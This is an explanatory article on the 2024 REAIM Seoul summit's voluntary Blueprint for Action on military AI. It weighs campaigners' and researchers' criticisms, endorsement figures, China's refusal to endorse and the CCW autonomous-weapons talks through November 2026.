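# Criticism and defence of the 2024 Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action on military AI

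## What did the Seoul summit agree?

The Seoul summit produced the Blueprint for Action, a voluntary document of 20 paragraphs that 61 states supported. South Korea hosted the summit on 9 and 10 September 2024. It was the second in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series of international summits on how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023, and Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026.

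The Blueprint created no legal obligations for the states that endorsed it, and this is the source of much of the dispute over it. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some arms-control writers and researchers, objected that it was not binding and did not prohibit anything. Its defenders replied that shared expectations develop gradually and that fewer governments would have endorsed a stronger text.

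### Why the summits began

For most of the preceding decade, governments' joint discussions of military AI were about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an article on the first summit, points out that the group had come little closer to a ban by early 2023. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision.

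Much of what armies do with AI falls outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A decision-support system, for example, is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. It is not an autonomous weapon, because it fires nothing, but it can influence who gets killed. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), the coalition Stop Killer Robots pointed to Israel's reported use in Gaza of a system that suggested human targets, and to American use of such software in Iraq and Syria to identify military objects. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, writes in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the founders started REAIM because they wanted to get beyond the narrower Geneva talks.

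The Dutch government announced the first summit at the UN in 2022 and consulted states by region beforehand. About 2,000 people came to The Hague. Some 80 states joined the closed government meeting, and 57 of them supported its outcome document, the Call to Action. The hosts also announced a Global Commission, an expert body to clarify what responsible military AI would involve.

REAIM's two founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, seem to have had somewhat different aims. Wopke Hoekstra, then Dutch foreign minister, promised in a statement from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) that his country would remain "a driving force behind efforts to conclude international agreements in this area". The Dutch embassy in Seoul still described such agreements as the ultimate aim in Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024). South Korea has been more cautious.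 Its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI other than autonomous weapons called it "premature" to set up legally binding instruments (treaties or protocols that create duties for the states that join them) before states share an understanding of responsible use. Anyone judging the Blueprint by REAIM's purpose therefore has to choose which founder's view of that purpose to use.

### How REAIM differs from the CCW and the General Assembly

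REAIM is a conference on military AI of every kind. Its hosts decide whom to invite, and they left Russia out of both The Hague and Seoul because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also invite companies, academics and campaigners, who debate with officials in open sessions while ministers hold a separate closed meeting. Diplomats call this mixture a "1.5-track" format, "track 1" being talks between governments alone. REAIM cannot make law. The arms-control writers Klare and Liang (2024) say in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that the process deals in "nonbinding, voluntary measures only".

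The CCW has 128 member states, including Russia. Its members can add protocols to the treaty that bind the states that join them. Its expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. In 2023 the members gave the group a mandate, quoted in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft parts of an agreement, but the members had not yet agreed whether it would be legally binding.

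The UN General Assembly includes every UN member and can take up any subject. Its ordinary resolutions are recommendations, but it can also adopt the text of a treaty or order negotiations on one, and it does so by vote. In December 2024 it adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a resolution proposed by South Korea and the Netherlands, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. In the CCW group, which works by consensus, a single objection can block a decision. Because the Assembly can act without consensus, Stop Killer Robots told governments just before the Seoul summit to take a treaty on autonomous weapons there and not let initiatives like REAIM distract them.

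### How the Blueprint was made

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the Seoul summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 people from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to foreign ministry figures in the Korea Herald report *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Daum News, 2024). The summit had three main panels and 47 smaller sessions. Korean companies showed their products in the hotel lobby, and Stop Killer Robots had complained in advance that the event gave a platform to firms with an interest in selling military AI.

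Shortly before the summit, Vestner and Cleobury reported in Just Security that a group of 35 countries, including China, had already negotiated and agreed on the Blueprint. If they were right, the ministers who met in Seoul had a finished document to support or decline. China declined, so by their count at most 34 of the 61 endorsing states had negotiated the text, and at least 27 endorsed it without having done so.

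Those states may still have had some influence earlier. In the first half of 2024 the organisers held workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, plus an online one for Europe and North America. Sessions with outside experts came first, followed by closed government meetings. Harjani considers the inclusion of smaller and poorer countries perhaps the most important feature of these workshops. But being consulted about a region's concerns gives a state much less influence than negotiating the wording.

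Vestner and Cleobury also reported that the Blueprint was supposed to lead to a "Plan for Action" in 2025. The next summit did not take place until February 2026, and its document is titled Pathways to Action.

### What the text contains

The REAIM Summit's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), in the copy that Digital Watch hosts, has a short preamble and then the words "we invite all stakeholders", followed by 20 numbered paragraphs that each begin with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize", "stress" or "encourage". Only three begin with "commit", and they cover further discussion, cooperation on training and expertise, and more dialogue.

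Paragraphs 1 to 6 concern international peace and security. The endorsers accept that AI may bring benefits, including greater precision, better protection of civilians, and help with peacekeeping and with checking compliance with arms-control agreements. They also acknowledge risks: design flaws, biased data, deliberate misuse, arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for going to war. Paragraph 4 lists five uses that could deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 5 covers weapons of mass destruction, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In paragraph 6 the endorsers back security measures to keep dangerous military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a term the text does not define, but say these measures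 should not cut anyone off from the technology's civilian benefits.

Paragraphs 7 to 12 are about putting responsible AI into practice. States should have national strategies, policies and, where appropriate, legislation. Paragraph 9 contains six principles, which are the core of the document:

- AI applications should be ethical and "human-centric".
- Their use must comply with national and international law.
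- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences.
- Humans should keep "appropriate" involvement, including in the use of force.
- The personnel concerned should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system puts out.

Paragraph 10 has the longest list of practical tools, including testing protocols, continuous monitoring, national oversight and training. The endorsers promise to take part in discussions and promote dialogue on developing such measures, but they do not promise to test or monitor anything.

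In paragraph 11, the states that endorsed the Blueprint encourage legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law before adopting it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges the protocol's parties to carry out such reviews. Harjani notes that few countries have the capacity to do them, and that it is much harder to define what to review in general-purpose software than in a missile. The same paragraph includes confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, to make rivals less likely to misread each other. Paragraph 12 adds that none of these efforts should hamper research and innovation.

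The last part, paragraphs 13 to 20, covers future governance. Its most practical provisions are on capacity-building, which means helping states, especially developing countries, acquire the expertise they need to use military AI responsibly and take part in the debate about it. Paragraph 18 recommends a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". Paragraph 19 lists other forums working on the subject, including the CCW expert group and the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and stresses that they should complement one another. Vestner and Cleobury observed that the states neither called for negotiations on regulation nor recommended any particular way forward.

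### What it added to the Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 paragraphs to the Blueprint's 20, but it is much vaguer. It does not contain the words "weapon" or "nuclear", and it refers only to international law in general, without naming international humanitarian law (the body of law that governs conduct in war). It also omits legal reviews and confidence-building measures. The Blueprint includes all of these and is firmer on responsibility. Its endorsers acknowledged that humans remain accountable, whereas the 2023 supporters said only that they would "work to ensure" this.

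Officials still oversold the change. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that states were "making further concrete steps", including laying out what kind of risk assessments should be made and how confidence-building measures can be taken (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). But the text doesn't describe any risk assessment or explain how to carry out any confidence-building measure. It only remarks in the preamble that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", and encourages confidence-building measures in paragraph 11. The 2023 document already had a paragraph on the need to assess the risks of different applications in different military contexts.

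The Blueprint's wording on data is, if anything, weaker than that of the 2023 Call to Action. The Call to Action held that adequate mechanisms for data protection and data quality "should be established and ensured from the early design phase". Paragraph 17 of the Blueprint instead acknowledges that states and others need "further discussions" on the matter. Harjani counts data governance among the three points in the Blueprint with the most promise for developing norms. That may be right, but the promise was already there in 2023.

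### What endorsement means

Endorsing the Blueprint is a public statement of support with no legal effect. Klare and Liang write that 61 countries "signed" it, which is a natural way to put it, but the word suggests a treaty. A state that endorsed the Blueprint and then ignored paragraph 9 would break the law only if its conduct also violated an obligation it already had, such as one under the UN Charter or international humanitarian law.

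An endorsement can contribute to a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may exist without a treaty. Harjani defends the Blueprint on these grounds. He thinks that a binding agreement may not arrive soon, if ever, so a good deal may depend on whether processes such as REAIM can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour. South Korea's 2025 submission to the UN repeats the six principles of paragraph 9 almost word for word, but this is weak evidence that the Blueprint's wording is spreading, since South Korea hosted the summit and could be expected to repeat its own document.

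### Who judged it

The verdicts on the Blueprint come from campaigners, writers on arms control, researchers and officials of international bodies. Stop Killer Robots, which unites more than 270 non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and judges every forum by whether it brings that treaty closer. Its statement on Seoul predates the summit, so it is a criticism of the enterprise and not of the finished text. Klare and Liang write for the Arms Control Association, an American organisation that follows arms agreements of all kinds. Researchers at think tanks and universities, Harjani among them, tend to ask whether anyone will carry the recommendations out and who will pay. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, joined the UN Secretary-General in October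 2023 in calling for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) told Reuters that the Blueprint was "an incremental step forward" and that going too fast could put many countries off. He knows the process well, but his institute is involved in it. UNIDIR reported on the regional consultations before Seoul in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, and says it "played a key role" at the summit in A Coruña (UNIDIR, 2026).

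## Why did campaigners against autonomous weapons object?

In its statement before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots called the meeting "unlikely to deliver" and gave four reasons. It said that REAIM does not call for prohibitions, avoids the question of whether armies' current uses of AI are acceptable, gives a platform to companies that want to sell military AI, and distracts governments from negotiating a treaty.

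In a press release for the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint contained binding rules or even recommended new legal safeguards. It expected the summit to produce more "unenforceable guidelines".

### The missing prohibitions

The campaign is right about the text. Only paragraph 4 of the Blueprint mentions AI-enabled weapons. In it, the endorsers recognise that "possible high impact applications" deserving policy attention "could include" them. This wording is hedged twice and leads to nothing beyond attention. "AI-enabled weapons" is also a much broader category than autonomous weapons, since it includes a missile that uses image recognition to home in on a target a person has picked. The words "autonomous weapons" occur only in paragraph 19, in the names of the Geneva expert group and of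 a UN resolution.

Outside the passage on nuclear weapons, paragraph 9(e) comes closest to setting a limit. The endorsers acknowledge that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", with "appropriate measures" relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots wants "meaningful human control". That phrase is also open to interpretation, but the campaign wants a treaty to define it in law, whereas the Blueprint gives "appropriate" no legal definition. Human involvement could mean an officer approving every strike, or an officer switching on a weapon and leaving it to search a district for targets for a day. The paragraph doesn't establish whether the second officer is involved enough.

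The endorsers affirmed in paragraph 7 that military AI must comply with international law, which forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. The Blueprint therefore rules out only conduct that was already unlawful.

Its defenders can answer that a treaty on autonomous weapons was a matter for other forums. In paragraph 19, the endorsers wanted the various initiatives to complement one another "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere, so a government could endorse the Blueprint without giving up its position in the Geneva talks. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks REAIM should have produced the prohibitions itself, but a weaker one to the campaign's 2026 complaint, because a sentence advising states to negotiate a treaty would have been as voluntary as the rest of the document. The same wording also allowed a government to endorse the Blueprint and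 go on opposing a treaty.

The Geneva talks give some idea of how much states were willing to accept. In September 2026 the CCW expert group adopted its "elements", the building blocks of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Under these elements, as summarised in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should also suitably limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. These terms are far more definite than "appropriate human involvement".

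The ICRC pointed out that the Geneva group had not agreed on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. A two-day summit on all of military AI was unlikely to agree on a prohibition when a specialised group with a three-year mandate could not. This comparison is slightly too generous to the summit, however, because the Geneva group needed consensus, whereas the hosts in Seoul could have offered a stricter text and accepted fewer endorsements.

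### The question about Gaza

Stop Killer Robots also wrote that, given the reported use in Gaza of software that recommends targets, states trying to shape norms should decide whether they accept the way armies now use AI and what standard a use must meet to count as responsible. If they could not, it saw "little utility" in the REAIM discussions.

The Blueprint mentions no war, army or system, so it fails a test that requires it to judge one army's conduct in a current war. Paragraph 4 does include decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve attention, which goes further than states did in 2023. A text meant for general endorsement was never likely to judge a particular army, so a fairer test is whether it contains criteria that others could apply.

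The Blueprint contains one standard that might work. Under paragraph 9(f), the relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs. An analyst who cannot explain why the software flagged a particular person would fail that standard. But the Blueprint sets no threshold. It does not specify how long a human should spend on a recommendation, what error rate is too high, or what an army should do when nobody can explain an output. The word "trust" is also an odd choice, because a well-known danger with such software is that people trust it too readily. The Geneva elements of 2026 call for measures against this tendency, known as automation bias. The Blueprint refers to "data, algorithmic and other biases" but does not specifically address over-reliance.

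This seems to me the strongest of the campaign's objections, since it concerns the very uses of AI that REAIM exists to discuss.

It also fits awkwardly with the campaign's demand that states concentrate on a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞, the Geneva elements exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. Software that recommends a target for a human to approve would normally fall outside them. The campaign has tried to close this gap by asking for law on both kinds of system. Its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said in 2026 that the military AI under discussion at REAIM must face "the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons. But the negotiations it pressed for in 2024 and 2026 were about autonomous weapons, and a treaty on those could leave the Gaza question unresolved.

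### Companies with something to sell

The summit gave companies a platform. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes two days of exhibits and demonstrations, at which Korean companies took the opportunity to learn about responsible use and "to promote their products and technologies to visitors from around the world". The ministry apparently saw no problem with this, but Stop Killer Robots objected because it thought the event would put the concerns of the military and the arms industry first, and both have an interest in more automation.

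Whether the companies influenced the Blueprint is a separate question. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) discuss the danger of regulatory capture, by which they mean industry engagement turning into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. They see good reasons to involve companies, which develop much of the technology and know what it can do. Many governments have told the UN that this knowledge helps to keep rules realistic.

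REAIM's defenders can point out that states negotiated the Blueprint and that ministers met without the companies. Blanchard and Bruun would not accept this as sufficient, because they argue that formal control over a decision does not guarantee an independent decision, and that officials need enough knowledge of their own to set the terms on which companies take part. Their argument is a reason to worry about REAIM, but it is not evidence that anyone captured it.

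Paragraph 12 of the Blueprint says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. A manufacturer would like that assurance, but so would a defence ministry that wants to buy the product, so the wording does not show who asked for it. To prove that industry captured the process, a critic would need drafts or testimony from negotiators showing that companies got language changed. The campaign's statement includes neither. The campaign's members also attended the A Coruña summit, so the format is open to critics, although a campaigner in the audience does not have the same opportunity to make an impression as a company with a stand in the lobby.

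### The treaty talks up to November 2026

Of the four charges, distraction mattered most, because the Geneva talks had stalled and the campaign hoped the General Assembly would order negotiations in autumn 2024.

The CCW talks had already run into trouble by December 2021, 14 months before the first REAIM summit. The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, at which they can set a new course. After that month's conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules.

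The General Assembly did not order negotiations in 2024 either. In a statement to the CCW's members that November, two months after the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots (2024) attributed this to certain states, whose efforts had confined formal work on an instrument to the CCW for the time being.

Support for negotiations nevertheless grew. The Netherlands chaired the expert group and from 2024 drafted and revised the "rolling text" that became the elements. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil declared, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. A year later the number had passed 70. But in remarks published by ThePrint in March 2026, the group's chair said that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026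 deadline for a binding agreement, and that consensus was hard to reach even on non-binding elements. When the group finished in September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the group's report understated the progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The number of states that wanted a treaty by then depends on what is counted. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Because an instrument need not be binding, 163 is too high a count of the states that supported a treaty. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots published a narrower count in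 *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The states arrived at that conference with very different plans. The United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could amend as technology changed and apply at once without waiting for ratification. It added that well-used autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Seven countries wanted a protocol within about a year, and a further proposal allowed two years. 日本時事新聞 compares these plans with the result:

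| Plan | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal for a protocol by 2028 | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

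Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028, according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told one another in the corridors, but he follows the drafting in more detail than the news agencies do. He reports that supporters of a treaty gave up the commitment to a protocol in stages on the last night, and that by two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

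Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group is to consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states to implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

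Reactions to the UN talks differed widely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could look half empty. The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the members had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument". Stop Killer Robots called the same mandate "watered-down" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

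The wording partly supports both readings. Under the 2023 mandate the group could only formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself, which is real progress in drafting. There was no progress on legal force, and any one member can still prevent the group from recommending a protocol in 2028. The conference failed by the standard the campaign had set in August, when it announced that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument" would be acceptable in 2026.

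### Did REAIM slow the talks?

The reports of the conference by AP, AFP, Løvold and 日本時事新聞 do not mention REAIM. They attribute the result to the consensus rule and to resistance from military powers, chiefly Russia and the United States. REAIM can hardly have distracted Russia, which the hosts did not invite to The Hague or Seoul. The United States had already helped to block negotiations in 2021. The Netherlands co-founded REAIM and also chaired the drafting of the text that campaigners wanted as the basis for a treaty, so taking part in one process did not stop it from working hard on the other.

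A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Diplomats have limited time, and in the autumn when the campaign wanted a negotiating mandate from the General Assembly, South Korea and the Netherlands were promoting their own resolution there on military AI. A voluntary process may also let a government look active while it avoids a harder commitment. In 2026 the United States defended a non-binding document on the grounds that it could keep up with technology, which resembles the "flexible" approach the Blueprint's endorsers recommended in paragraph 18. But this is weak evidence for the charge, because the United States had long resisted binding rules. Critics would need to identify a government that would have pushed for a treaty but held back because of REAIM, and the campaign's Seoul statement does not name one.

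In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) proposed using Article 8 of the CCW to break the deadlock. Under that article, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks every member for its view. If a majority agrees, meaning at least 65 of the 128, a negotiating conference follows, open to non-members too. This would get round the veto on starting negotiations, which had blocked them in 2021 and did so again three months after the campaign made its proposal.

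## What do the 61 endorsements show?

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, and about 30 governments that had sent representatives did not. Critics took the refusals as a sign that many states would not accept even a mild, voluntary text. Whether they are right depends on why those governments declined and on the figures, nearly all of which differ between published accounts.

### Who came and who endorsed

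On the last day of the summit, Lee reported for Reuters that "about 60" countries had endorsed the document. Two days later, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the official figure of 61. Two more countries seem to have joined since, as HCSS, the Dutch think tank that runs the Global Commission's secretariat, gave a total of 63 in October 2025.

Sources differ on how many governments attended. An early Reuters story, Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, reported that 96 nations sent government representatives, which would mean that 35 declined to endorse the blueprint. But the Korean ministry's statement gives "over 90 states" for the ministerial meeting, and Klare and Liang give 90. The figure of 96 probably counts the countries of all participants, including those who were not officials. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS (2024),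 which brought Chinese experts to Seoul, wrote of participants from "96 countries and regions". If slightly more than 90 governments took part, about 30 declined, which matches most reports.

The Japan Times wrongly named Russia among the participants that refused to back the Blueprint. The hosts had not invited Russia, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 and declined the Blueprint in 2024, but some accounts misreport this. *AI in Warfare*, from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, listed China among the Blueprint's endorsers, while Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) left China out of the endorsers of both documents.

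India and Israel also attended but declined to endorse the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Harjani noted for RSIS that only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed it in Southeast Asia by January 2025. That is a poor result for a region that hosted one of the preparatory workshops.

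### Is 61 a low number?

About two thirds of the governments at the summit endorsed the Blueprint, but fewer than a third of the UN's 193 members did. The second figure understates support, because the hosts chose whom to invite and absent governments did not necessarily object to the Blueprint.

Support is hard to compare with 2023 because sources differ on how many countries endorsed that year's Call to Action. At the end of the first summit, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, announced that more than 60 countries had already done so. A month later Just Security put the number at 57, and HCSS has since given 58. If Hoekstra was right, Seoul drew almost no more endorsements than the first summit. By HCSS's totals for the two years, support grew by five states.

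The fall in 2026 is much clearer. On the closing day, Reuters counted 35 endorsements among the 85 countries at A Coruña. Three weeks later, Harjani and Mei Ching Liu counted 40 in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The shares in the table are based on the later totals and are approximate because a state could have endorsed a document without attending the summit.

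| Summit | First count | Later total | States attending | Share of those attending | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 to over 60 | 58 | About 80 | About 70% | 30% |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | 63 | Over 90 | 66–69% | 33% |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | 45 | 85 | 53% | 23% |

The Blueprint therefore had about as much support as its predecessor and much more than its successor. Its support was weaker among the nine nuclear-armed states, whose conduct matters most to its clause on nuclear weapons. Four of them endorsed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan. The United States and China did not endorse the successor in 2026. Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 22 are members of the European Union, four are African and three are Latin American.

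Several things changed between Seoul and A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu think the process also lost momentum when the third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation fits her colleague Persi Paoli's warning in Seoul about going too fast, and it is the best support the Blueprint's defenders have for their claim that a stronger text would have driven states away. But transatlantic relations were deteriorating at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the 2026 figures how many states declined to endorse because the text was firmer.

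### What critics made of the refusals

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who ran a panel in Seoul, called the result disappointing in the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). She considered the Blueprint's principles the lowest common denominator, yet roughly 30 governments still would not endorse them. Klare and Liang also noted that 30 countries did not endorse the text despite its "relatively unrestrictive proposals".

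Rosen concluded that states still dispute what "responsible AI" means, with democracies taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian governments. The list of states that didn't endorse the Blueprint doesn't fit that division very well. India and Israel are democracies, and China had endorsed a statement on responsible military AI the year before. Rosen was more persuasive when she warned that a lack of consensus doesn't mean a lack of concern. She reported that in one session, Chinese representatives privately expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Israel had endorsed neither REAIM document nor the American Political Declaration.

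Harjani and Liu, writing about the 2026 document, called endorsement a "barometer" of states' support for limits on military AI. That is accurate only if governments that want limits endorse the document and those that oppose limits do not. The reasons governments have given for their decisions suggest that this is often untrue.

### The reasons governments gave

In 2025 the organisers held five regional consultations and asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the first two documents. Many states that had declined to endorse the Blueprint kept attending. Afina, who attended all five consultations, concluded in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) that non-endorsement "did not necessarily reflect a lack of political will to engage".

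Some objections were to the content, but not because it was too strict. Several Latin American and Caribbean states feared that the clause on nuclear weapons could legitimise weapons they want abolished. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the Blueprint's assurance that the clause did not prejudice "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" evidently did not satisfy them. States from the region also wanted more emphasis on preventing risks. Some other participants wanted the documents to specify which forms of human involvement are acceptable for which uses.

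These objections are a problem for the barometer theory and for the Blueprint's defenders, who tend to assume that each step towards a stronger text loses states. Some governments stayed out because the Blueprint was too weak for them or seemed to accept weapons they reject. Afina does not give numbers, so nobody can say whether a stronger text would have gained more states than it lost.

Other governments did not endorse for administrative reasons. A few first saw the text at the summit, too late to complete clearance procedures that can involve several ministries. Some had no national policy on military AI to compare the text with, or no ministry clearly in charge of the subject. In some cases the organisers had invited two ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them.

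Slow paperwork was probably not the main obstacle in Seoul, because endorsements rose only from 61 to 63 in about a year. Endorsements from the A Coruña summit later rose from 35 to 45, so delay probably mattered more there. However, a national policy can take years to complete, and some of the states waiting for their own may not have finished it.

The consultations warrant some caution. South Korea and Spain, the hosts of the second and third summits, paid for Afina's study. Only governments still willing to talk took part, and a diplomat speaking to the organisers may find it more polite to blame a clearance procedure than the document. Even so, the governments' own accounts are much better evidence of their motives than a count of endorsements.

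### Objections to the forum and its sponsors

A significant number of states said during the consultations that they doubted whether a forum outside the UN was suitable in the long run for talks between governments. Some argued that the UN has clear rules of procedure and lets every state help negotiate its documents. Small delegations added that they could not follow every process and would put the UN first. HCSS, which is not hostile to REAIM, acknowledges the criticism that the summits lack the UN's inclusiveness and formal legitimacy.

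This objection predates the Blueprint. Vestner and Cleobury recalled in Just Security that Brazil, India and South Africa supported the first summit but declined the Call to Action because they were wary of building norms outside the UN. The organisers hoped to win all three over in Seoul. India declined again, and none of the three is on Spain's list for 2026. CENJOWS calls India's approach "wait and watch" and advises against it, arguing that India would do better to help write the rules now than to seek changes later, as it had to with nuclear agreements.

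Harjani and Liu call it misleading to say that the General Assembly's work on military AI drew support away from the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions and meant them to complement REAIM. Whatever the sponsors intended, a small foreign ministry that prefers the UN and has one official for both processes could still have given the summits less support.

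The shared sponsorship is more useful for judging another complaint, that the whole initiative is Western-led. Afina heard this from a number of participants, some of whom worried about double standards. But 159 states voted for the 2024 resolution, including at least 96 that are not among the Blueprint's 63 endorsers. Few of those 96 can have found the two sponsors themselves unacceptable. The vote is weaker evidence of what they thought of the Blueprint's content, because the resolution was mainly a request for states' views and a report, which is easier to support than a list of principles.

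REAIM's organisers have tried to make it less Western. Kenya and Singapore co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Kenya and Pakistan each hosted a consultation in 2025. But a few governments still asked how the hosts decide whom to invite, and because Russia was excluded, REAIM does not include all the major military powers. Inviting Russia would have answered that second criticism, but it would also have given the Russian government a platform during the war in Ukraine.

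### Why did China stay out?

China's absence received the most attention and is the hardest to explain. China had helped to negotiate the text, according to Vestner and Cleobury, and much of what its delegation said in Seoul was similar to the Blueprint. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that Ma Shengkun, the senior arms-control official who led the delegation, called on major powers to be prudent, assess risks, train personnel and prevent an arms race.

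The government did not explain why it then withheld its endorsement. When a journalist asked about the summit the next day, the spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles, including a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and promised that China would remain "open and constructive" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024).

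Outsiders have offered several explanations for why China did not endorse the Blueprint. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it had no part in creating. But China did have a part in this one, if Vestner and Cleobury are right. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggested that Beijing wanted freedom to compete with the United States and preferred UN-led frameworks. China does prefer the UN, but it already did in 2023. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China recommended working through the UN that year and still signed the Call to Action. Something else must have changed by 2024, either in the text or in Beijing's calculations.

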